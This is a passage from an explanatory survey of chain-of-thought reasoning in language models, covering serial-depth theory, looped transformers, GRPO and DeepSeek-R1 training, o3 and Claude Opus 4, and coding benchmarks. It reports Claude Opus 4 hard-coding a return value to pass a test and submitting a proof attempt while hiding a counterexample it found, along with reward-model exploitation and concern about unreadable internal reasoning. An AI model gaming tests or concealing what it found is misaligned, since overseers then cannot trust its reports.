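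If every step follows the same rule, as in carrying digits in long addition, an example with T steps provides T observations of that rule, so the model needs roughly 1/T as many examples to learn it. If each step follows a different rule, an example provides only one observation of each, and this saving is no longer guaranteed.

Noise also makes a process harder to learn from its final states alone. Suppose each step has two possible outcomes and the right one occurs 80% of the time, a lead of 60 percentage points. After five such steps, the right final state occurs only about 54% of the time, and the lead has shrunk to 8 points. The number of examples needed to identify the more common outcome grows with the inverse square of the lead, so someone who saw only the final states would need about 60 times as many examples as someone who looked at a single step.

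In experiments on artificial data, Wang and colleagues found that written steps helped more when the rule stayed the same, and that the relative advantage of written steps grew with noise. But their theory assumes a model that counts outcomes in its examples and picks the most frequent. That is a reasonable simplification for prompts with worked examples. It describes reasoning models much less well, because they usually get no examples.

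### Where steps help in practice

If a chain of thought helps by easing the limit on serial computation, it should help most with problems that need many dependent steps and do little for questions that a model can answer by recalling a fact. The best-known evidence predates reasoning models. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, giving 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbol-manipulation tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

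The team then ran its own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. The gain reached 66.9 points on the word problems in GSM8K, but there was almost none on common-sense questions and reading comprehension. The pattern was clearest on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, where as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

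Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. Chain of thought helped mostly with carrying it out, as the serial explanation predicts, and a model that passed its equations to a conventional solver did better still. The results fit the locality-of-experience explanation less well, because chain of thought brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require combining several facts.

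These averages may understate the benefit if some direct answers contained reasoning, although Sprague and colleagues checked that the answers came early in the output. They studied only models that reasoned because they were prompted to, so the results can't be carried over to models trained to reason.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) looked at depth more directly, testing three open, non-reasoning models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. It limited direct answers to 32 or 64 tokens on most tasks. A chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points on two sets of mathematics problems, and by 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and the science questions in ARC-Challenge.

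The same pattern appeared within a single test, GSM8K, which is stronger evidence. As problems required more calculations, the largest model's accuracy fell sharply when it answered directly but hardly changed when it used a chain of thought.

| Calculations in the problem | Direct answer | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
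| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row covers only 14 problems, but a larger set of competition problems showed the same trend. Memorized answers don't explain the gap, because it stayed about as large when Kurtulush used versions of the problems with different names and numbers.

This is good evidence that serial depth matters, but not that the theorems explain why. For the smallest of the three models, the formal limit that Kurtulush started from applies only to prompts whose length is a number with more than 10³⁴ digits. The chain of thought also gave the models more computation of every kind, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that extra computation from the benefit of recording intermediate results. The flat scores on MMLU and ARC-Challenge are harder to interpret, since the models may have seen many of the questions in training and had little room to improve on ARC-Challenge.

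A chain of thought did not harm performance on shallow questions, though Kurtulush had also expected it to. The one clear loss was in programming, where the smallest model scored 28.7 points lower when it explained its approach before writing the code, while the largest scored 23.2 points higher. Kurtulush offers no explanation for the drop.

### Long proofs that hurt

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) report the strangest result for the serial explanation. They assembled more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof that it is true or false. They trained some models to write out the proof before answering and others to answer directly. They used only statements with proofs up to the median length for training, then tested the models on statements that needed longer proofs.

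The title refers to the shape of the task. The models that wrote proofs did better on "round loaf" tasks, which have a wide variety of statements and fairly short proofs. The models that answered directly did better, by as much as 50 percentage points, on "baguette" tasks, which have little variety and long proofs.

One of the two tasks has long proofs but doesn't need serial computation, so it is less surprising than it seems. Deciding whether one of its statements is true only requires checking whether a given proposition appears in a list. The proof goes through the list entry by entry, but a network can compare all the entries at once.

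The other is a real puzzle based on a harder version of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole), and its proofs can be exponentially long. Direct answers had their 50-point lead here. Models that wrote out proofs generally made fewer outright errors about what was true or false, but they often failed to finish. In the Kempner Institute's summary of the work, *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), Tong and Çakar suggest that long reasoning dilutes the information needed for the answer. The lack of variety may also have helped the direct models, since statements that look alike make it easier to learn a shortcut that avoids the proof.

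Tong and colleagues found a similar reversal on a much simpler task, following chains of the form "A implies B, B implies C". They warn against applying the result to models trained by reinforcement learning to write their own reasoning. Their own models learned to copy proofs produced by a search program, dead ends included, and nothing in the training rewarded them for stopping in time. The experiment shows that written steps don't always help on a problem that needs serial steps, because the model must also produce them reliably for as long as the problem requires. This doesn't refute the theorems, which concern what is possible when every token is right.

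### Computation that is not written down

Filler tokens, such as the row of dots that failed to help models in 2022, should do little for serial problems. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. Adding dots allows more parallel computation but doesn't increase the number of steps the network can perform in sequence.

Extra room for parallel computation can still be useful. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers to decide whether a list contains three items that add up to zero. The task requires checking many combinations but very few sequential steps, and the transformers could solve it with filler tokens but not without them. However, the training was difficult and worked only with specially designed examples. Ordinary models have since picked up some of this ability. In December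 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported that several recent models answering without a chain of thought did better on mathematics problems when the prompt ended with filler, such as a count from one upward.

Looped transformers do add rounds. They feed the output of a group of layers back into the same layers before producing a token, which researchers call recurrent depth. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explained the method in September 2026 using Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with 22 layers. Each token passes through all 22 layers twice, which makes 44 rounds of computation from the weights of 22 layers. Another model, Ouro, runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 rounds.

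The intermediate results stay inside the network as lists of numbers, so nobody can read them. Looping also works separately on each token. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) points out that a looped transformer passes no more hidden information from one token to the next than an ordinary one does, so its internal reasoning can't build up over a whole answer unless the model writes something down. A model with a fixed number of loops also stays within TC0. To follow five cards through a list of any length, it would have to run more loops for longer lists.

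Looping a model's layers tests the serial explanation because it adds depth without adding text. Raschka describes a 2025 model that can run the same four layers a variable number of times. Its score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, largely leveled off after about eight loops, while its scores on GSM8K and programming tasks kept improving with more. In separate 2025 experiments, looping improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed the number of facts a model could store. Written steps help with the same kinds of task as looping and fail to help with the same kinds, which suggests that part of the benefit of a chain of thought comes from serial depth.

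On September 1, 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses the method. The report relied on one anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded in a post that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny the looping, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed to that post.

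Press accounts differ on how certain it is that Astra uses looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, presents the looping as fact and reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka, writing on September 9, considers looping highly likely but notes that OpenAI had not confirmed it and that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. The limit on depth therefore comes from OpenAI, but the claim that the model loops comes from reporting. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that there are three or four loops, assuming that the stack itself is shallower than GPT-4's.

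The two accounts also disagree about the savings. Kahn cites studies in which looped models needed 50% to 90% less computing power for the same performance. Raschka explains that running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 layers once, and that looping mainly saves the memory needed to store the weights. A September 2026 comparison that held computation per token equal estimated that looping reduces training computation by 7% to 18%.

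By Pachocki's figure, Astra performs at most twice as many rounds of serial computation per token as GPT-4, a model from 2023. A chain of thought of a thousand tokens allows about a thousand times as many rounds as a single token, so Astra still has to work through most long problems in writing.

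## Trained reasoning: how o3 and Claude Opus 4 learned to work in steps

A chain of thought helps only if the model writes useful steps. In the prompting experiments, people supplied examples of such steps or relied on what the model had already learned from its training text. In a further stage of training, reasoning models like o3 and Claude Opus 4 write their own chains of thought, and the training reinforces those that lead to good results.

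Developers already had other ways to improve a model's answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate solutions that people have written. These are expensive to collect, and according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, they often leave out the checking and rethinking the writers did. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training favors the answers it scores highly. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a program can instead check the outcome of many reasoning tasks, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. A training signal from such a check is called a verifiable reward.

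### One round of training

Suppose the model is given the cafeteria problem, whose answer is 9. It answers eight times, with some randomness, so its chains of thought differ. A program compares the final answer in each one with 9. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the simplest scoring rule, in which a match gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. The program doesn't check the working. Training then adjusts the network slightly, so that the tokens in successful chains become more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. The next round uses other problems and the updated model.

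DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each chain with the others written for the same problem. The result is a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight chains are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct chain gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58.

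| Correct chains out of 8 | Advantage of a correct chain | Advantage of a wrong chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

A rare success therefore has a large effect on what the model learns. When all eight chains succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The method therefore depends on problems that the model solves some of the time.

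To update the model, GRPO multiplies each chain's advantage by the chain's probability under the new version divided by its probability under the version that generated it. It limits the effect of this ratio so that a few chains can't change the model too much in one update, and it subtracts a penalty when the model drifts far from a reference copy. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how much reward an unfinished chain will earn, which is difficult when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

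### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with its weights and a description of its training, but not the training data. Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the description that September. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" but thought it premature to draw conclusions about what happens inside its models.

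In the paper's cleanest experiment, DeepSeek trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, to reason through reinforcement learning alone. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model trained only to predict text. In a short prompt, DeepSeek told the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give the answer, but gave no advice on how to reason. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for using the right format. Each update used 32 problems with 16 chains for each, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 updates, for a total of about 5.3 million chains.

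On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students with numerical answers, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Both scores are well above the average human contestant's. The chains of thought also grew longer, although the reward did not depend on length. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

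R1-Zero increasingly checked its work, tried alternatives and backtracked, abandoning a line of reasoning to return to an earlier point. In one example DeepSeek published, the model stops partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait", and starts again from the beginning. At one stage of training, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often.

DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed without being taught, but R1-Zero may have learned to use a pattern that was already in its base model's training data. That data included a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in it contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

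R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek put the final model, R1, through several more stages. DeepSeek first trained the base model to imitate a few thousand chains in a conversational style, including some from R1-Zero after filtering and correction by people. Reinforcement learning followed, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek then went back to the base model and trained it on about 800,000 examples, including roughly 600,000 examples of reasoning generated by the model from the previous stage. A last round of reinforcement learning added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

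| Model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 15.6% |
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 77.9% |
| Base model after imitating a few thousand chains | 59.0% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 74.0% |
| Base model after imitating about 800,000 examples | 78.1% |
| R1, after the last round of reinforcement learning | 79.8% |

This extra work added less than two points to R1-Zero's score, but it made the model better at following instructions and its output easier to read. It also makes R1's humanlike tone hard to interpret. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) warn that phrases resembling human thought may come from the examples DeepSeek selected rather than from anything the model discovered for itself.

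### Credit for whole chains and for single steps

Every token in a chain gets the same advantage. If a chain for the cafeteria problem said that 23 − 20 = 4 and 4 + 6 = 9, the two mistakes would cancel out, and training would make both of them more likely. A correct subtraction in a chain that goes wrong later would become less likely. Training on many chains partly corrects this, because a mistake that usually spoils the answer appears mostly in chains that fail. But if a faulty step doesn't affect the answer, the reward doesn't discourage it.

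The same thing can happen when code passes its tests for the wrong reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a task in which one test required a size of 10 for a particular input. Claude Opus 4 could not work out why, so it wrote a special case that returned 10, commented "This is clearly a hack", and eventually submitted it. A reward based only on the tests would give this program full marks. While training these models, Anthropic changed its coding tasks and reward signal to reduce the reward for such shortcuts.

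An alternative is to reward each step separately. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each step in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. A reward model trained on these marks was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers. The team used it only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

DeepSeek decided against reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they judged steps or whole answers. In its experience, a model in large-scale training learns to exploit the reward model's errors, which is one form of reward hacking (earning the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage). Retraining the reward model to fix those errors takes more computation and complicates the process. Checking a model's answer against a known answer is much harder to exploit.

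Rewarding outcomes is now the dominant approach, at least in published work. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the standard way to improve mathematical reasoning, typically with GRPO or a related method.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about o3

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an account as detailed as DeepSeek's. OpenAI (2025) states in the o3 system card that it trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and that this training teaches its models to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. At the launch, OpenAI added that it had increased both training computation and the amount of reasoning per answer by another factor of ten, and that performance was still improving.

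OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to use tools. During a chain of thought, o3 can search the web, run a Python program or crop an image, then continue from the result. Running a program replaces some of the long written calculations in which small errors build up.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), also by OpenAI, describes how o3 learned to check its own programs. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was simple but slow, and compared the two programs' outputs. OpenAI reports that this strategy emerged from training, without an engineer specifying it. For an earlier system, engineers had designed a procedure that generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped them by their output on test inputs and picked the most promising. o3 outperformed that system without using such a procedure.

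OpenAI has given no details of o3's architecture, as TechTalks' *What to know about o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's new reasoning models* (2025) points out. OpenAI describes the training data only in broad categories, such as public web pages and material from partners. The launch documents don't specify which problems o3 trained on or how OpenAI calculated the rewards, so it is unclear how closely o3's training resembled DeepSeek's.

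### What Anthropic has disclosed about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic has disclosed less about how Claude Opus 4 learned to reason. Its system card lists kinds of data, including public web pages up to March 2025, and names several training methods, such as human feedback and Constitutional AI, which trains a model using written principles. The programmer Simon Willison called the description of the data "vague".

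The system card mentions reinforcement learning mainly when describing problems that Anthropic found during training. In one case, Claude Opus 4 was asked to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The theorem was accidentally false. It claimed that one expression was never larger than another, but at x = y = z = −1 the first is 18 and the second is 0. Claude Opus 4 found this counterexample in its chain of thought, then submitted a plausible-looking proof attempt without mentioning it. Anthropic doesn't specify the reward for this task. If only proofs that passed the checker were rewarded, pointing out the error would have earned no more than a failed attempt.

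Developers using Claude Opus 4's thinking mode could set a thinking budget of at least 1,024 tokens, and Anthropic allowed up to 64,000 for some of its benchmark results. Anthropic's 2025 guide *Extended thinking* describes the budget as a target, not a strict limit, and reports diminishing returns from larger budgets on some tasks. The model could also think between uses of a tool, so one search result could influence the next search. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, developers can't set a budget from Claude Opus 4.7 onward and instead choose a level of effort.

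Claude Opus 4's input never included the summaries that another model made of its reasoning. When the user sent a new message, the input no longer included its earlier reasoning either. If the user then asked why it had given a certain answer, the input contained that answer but not the chain of thought that had produced it.

Anthropic (2025) states in the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, that it continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. This presumably means that no reward is based directly on the reasoning text. A reward for the final answer would still influence that text, because the update affects the tokens that led to the answer. DeepSeek did score R1's reasoning directly, for mixing languages and for harmful content.

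### The parts of a chain of thought

R1's full chains of thought are public, so Marjanović and colleagues could study their structure. They identified four stages and used GPT-4o to label them in 400 chains, with manual checks. R1 first defines the problem, usually by restating it and noting what it has to find. It then breaks the problem into parts and reaches a provisional answer. It reconsiders this answer, often several times, before settling on a final one.

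One of their examples is the question of how many bolts of fiber a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. R1 restates the question, works out that half of 2 is 1, and adds 2 + 1 to get 3. It then considers whether "half that much" could refer to something other than the blue fiber, concludes that it can't, and raises the same question again in slightly different words, without changing its answer.

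The amount of text R1 used to define the problem and settle on an answer varied little across the four kinds of task in the study. Most of the difference in length came from reconsidering. Sometimes R1 tried a new approach, but often it went back over one it had already examined, which the team calls rumination. R1 repeated itself more on harder mathematics problems.

A harder example shows how reconsidering can go wrong. Eight people sit around a table, and three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, want to sit together. R1 first treated the three as a block. Six units can sit around a table in 5! = 120 ways, and the three friends can sit in 3! = 6 orders within the block, which gives 720, the correct answer. R1 then checked this by fixing Pierre's seat and got 240, which counts only the arrangements with Pierre in the middle. It was still comparing approaches in its twentieth round, when it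 got 480.

Ideally, a person who checked an answer this way would work out which of the two methods had missed something. Marjanović and colleagues note that R1 keeps re-examining conclusions it has just expressed confidence in. They take this as a sign that its statements of confidence don't reflect the kind of monitoring people do when solving problems.

These four stages may not apply to every reasoning model. The team found a similar process in Qwen3, a Chinese open model, but a very different one in gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. It is unknown whether o3 or Claude Opus 4 follows the same pattern.

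### When a longer chain is worse

Marjanović and colleagues also examined how accuracy varies with chain length. They had R1 answer each of the 30 AIME problems 50 times and grouped the chains for each problem by length. On many problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. Accuracy followed the same pattern when R1 multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits. R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with more than twelve, whatever the chain length.

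Comparing chains for the same problem rules out the simplest explanation, that harder problems lead to both longer chains and more errors. But it doesn't prove that the extra text causes the errors. The team found some chains that started badly and grew long because R1 kept failing to find an answer. In others, R1 reached the right answer, wrongly concluded that it was mistaken and gave a different one, so continuing did do harm.

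The team also directly limited the length of R1's output on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Without a limit, R1 averaged 1,388 tokens, and cutting that by nearly half reduced accuracy only a little. This is better evidence that some of the text is unnecessary, though only on easy problems.

These results are consistent with OpenAI's finding that more test-time compute (the computation used to answer) improves results. A model can do better on average when it can reason for longer, even though its longest chains on any one problem are often the ones in which it got stuck. Marjanović and colleagues caution against reading their results as evidence against longer reasoning in general.

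### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using those it has. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If training only makes good chains more frequent, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts, whereas new abilities should let the trained model solve problems that the base model fails however often it tries.

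The training method is one reason to favor the more modest view. A chain can earn a reward only if the model writes it. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 will contain no correct chain about 98% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from that group. If the model never solves the problem, training has no correct chain to reinforce.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, from October 2026, cites several findings on this side. Base models can already backtrack and check their work, and one study found that reasoning models mainly learn when to do so. Another study recovered much of the gain for Qwen3 by starting the base model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright". The paper tests explanations like these against one another on hard competition problems. Its subtitle, "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", suggests that training adds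 only a modest amount.

DeepSeek's results support the same conclusion. Training the base model to imitate a few thousand chains raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. That is very little data for learning competition mathematics, so the examples probably taught the model to use what it had already learned. Some of them came from R1-Zero, so they may also have passed on methods found through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concludes that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions and a reliable check can bring it out.

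*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (February 2026) defends the opposite view. It points to experiments with artificial tasks, such as combining given numbers to reach a target, in which pass@k improved substantially after training. Such an improvement shouldn't happen if training only makes existing solutions more frequent. The paper argues that a model first becomes reliable at small tasks it can already solve, then combines them into longer solutions that the base model did not produce.

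This is plausible because errors compound across steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model will solve the ten-step problem about 35% of the time. The chance of getting at least one correct solution in sixteen attempts would then rise from less than 2% to almost 100%.

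In that example, the model learned no new kind of step in training, yet its success rate on the problem rose from 0.1% to 35%. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how many attempts the base model gets and on whether a new combination of familiar steps counts as a new ability. Someone using the model usually sees only one answer, so the higher success rate matters more to them than whether it counts as a new ability.

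## Checkable answers: why coding gains more than writing

The kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1 needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones automatically, millions of times. A program can do this for arithmetic and code, but nobody has an equivalent method for short stories.

### What can be checked

An error is checkable if something other than the model's own judgment can detect it. Suppose a model writes a program to total cafeteria bills. If a customer buys a $4 soup and a $2 roll and the program charges $7, anyone who runs it can see the error. If the model instead writes a paragraph for the cafeteria's website, a word count can show whether it keeps to the owner's 100-word limit, and the price list can show whether the soup costs $4. But there is no similar check for whether the opening sentence is dull, and two readers may disagree about it.

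Both programs and essays can therefore contain some errors that are easy to check and others that are not. Passing every test doesn't show that a program is easy for the next programmer to read, and a wrong date in an essay can be found by looking it up in an encyclopedia. But much more of what can go wrong in a program is easy to check, because it shows up when someone runs the program.

During training, a check supplies the reward. While the model is working, a check can reveal a wrong step, so the model backtracks because of evidence rather than just a second guess. A check can also help choose among several finished answers. If reasoning helps because of these checks, coding should gain more from it than writing does, and writing should gain more once someone provides a check for it.

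Rewards from automatic checks can't fully explain why coding gains more than writing. The models in Sprague and colleagues' meta-analysis reasoned only because they were prompted to, and they too gained mostly on mathematics and symbol manipulation. Code and mathematics also tend to need many steps that depend on earlier ones, which would produce much the same pattern of gains.

### Programming contests

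Programming contest problems are among the easiest to check, because each one specifies the input, the output and the time allowed, and the organizers run every entry against a set of tests. For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI simulated contests held after the models' training data ended. The contests came from Codeforces, a website that rates competitors by their results.

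| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th |

o1-ioi is a version of o1 that OpenAI trained further on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The extra training added 134 points to o1's rating. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests, which takes almost no ingenuity, added another 285.

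The full procedure, which engineers designed by hand, created more tests. The model wrote programs that generated 256 random inputs for each part of a problem, and others that checked whether those inputs obeyed the rules. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the checking programs accepted it. It then grouped the candidate solutions by their outputs on these inputs and ranked the groups using the test results and a learned scoring model. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest parts.

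At the olympiad, o1-ioi had the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants. It scored 213 points out of 600, close to the middle of the field. Submitting 50 of its programs per problem at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but the procedure for choosing which 50 to submit could not pick them out.

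o3 scored 395.64 with 50 submissions and without the hand-built procedure. OpenAI ran this test after the olympiad, using a later version of o3 with newer training data, and searched that data to confirm that the problems were not in it. The method of selection was simple: out of 1,024 attempts at each problem, OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. That seems to conflict with the finding that R1's longest chains on a problem were often its worst. But in the olympiad only the best submission for each part counts, and some of o3's extra computation probably went into testing.

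OpenAI published one of these tests. The problem is to find the entry at a given position in a list derived from a string of letters. o3 first wrote a fast program to do this, then a simple, slow one that builds the whole list. It ran both on ten random strings of one to four letters, looking up the first entry, one near the middle and the last for each string. The two programs' answers matched every time.

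If o3 had misread the problem, both programs could have contained the same mistake, and testing on four-letter strings is weak evidence of how the fast program handles long ones. However, the result came from running the programs and did not depend on how confident o3 was. R1 had no such check on the problem of eight people around a table, where it got 720 by one method and 240 by another. A program that went through all 5,040 possible seatings would have confirmed 720.

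OpenAI also tested the models on tasks closer to ordinary work. HackerRank Astra consists of 65 programming projects with no public tests. On the first attempt, o1-preview solved about 10 percentage points more of them than GPT-4o, and o1 solved about 3 points more than o1-preview, reaching 63.9%. Reasoning models therefore keep some of their advantage when they have no tests to consult. This fits the argument that checkable answers explain the gains in coding, because the models had already learned from checkable tasks. But it suggests that being able to check answers during use matters less than the contest results suggest. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the chain of thought, because the models also differ in their training.

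### Claude Opus 4's coding scores

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it called the model the best in the world at coding and reported a score of 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, the model receives the project's code and a description of the change needed, and tests determine whether its changes work.

Anthropic announced extended thinking on the same page as the 72.5%, but the notes on method at the end list that score under "No extended thinking", along with the 43.2% on Terminal-bench, a test of work at the command line. According to the notes, Anthropic reported the highest score it had achieved with or without extended thinking. The reported score for competition mathematics used extended thinking, and the score without it was only 33.9%.

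Claude Opus 4 still worked through these problems in steps. It had one tool for running commands and another for editing files, and the result of each command was added to the text it read next. An error message is an intermediate result too, but the model can't have made it up. This may explain why a separate chain of thought added so little, though Anthropic doesn't give a reason in its notes.

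Anthropic also reported a higher score of 79.4%, for which it ran several attempts at each problem. It discarded any that broke the project's visible tests, then used a scoring model to choose among the rest. Checking and selection raised the score by 6.9 points.

A much smaller model showed the opposite effect. *SWE-AGILE* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off on the same benchmark. With thinking off, the model took 44 steps on average and solved almost nothing (the paper gives the success rate as 0.03, which is at most 3%). When it reasoned before each step and then discarded that reasoning, it took 16 steps and solved 15.8%. When it kept all its earlier reasoning in view, it solved 12.4%. Thinking can therefore make a large difference to coding, but how much depends on the model and on how the program around it handles the reasoning text.

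### Reasoning when it would be better to run the code

Coding agents sometimes reason about what a program would do instead of running it to find out. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied 4,018 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems by a range of models. Some agents kept planning and hardly touched the code. Others issued a series of commands at once, each of which relied on the previous one having worked. Some stopped because they had already predicted the outcome, and did not test it.

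Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each attempt from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without being told whether the fix had worked. On a sample of 20 attempts, its ratings were close to those of four human experts. Attempts with higher ratings succeeded less often, and reasoning models' ratings were nearly three times as high as those of other models. A hard problem could cause both the overthinking and the failure, so the correlation alone doesn't establish that overthinking led to failure.

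More reasoning can still help agents. OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of the problems at high reasoning effort and 21.0% at low effort, though the full test cost $1,400 at high effort and $400 at low. Cuadron and colleagues also ran o1 twice on each problem at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking rating. This solved 27.3% of the problems for $800, and choosing from three attempts solved 30.3%. The ratings measured how far the agent had relied on its own predictions instead of feedback from the code, not whether its fix worked.

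### Coding in late 2026

According to *SLR-Eval* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026. The test can no longer distinguish the leading models, and researchers have turned to longer tasks.

The best-known measure for these is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent should complete half the time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put o3's horizon at about 110 minutes. It attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, as one would expect if they were learning to use feedback.

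METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended.

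The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Equal multiples may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

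Horizons on real work are much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with horizons that forecasters had estimated from models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecasters' estimates were extrapolations, not METR's measurements, but the gap shows how much a benchmark trend can overstate horizons when the work is messier than the tests.

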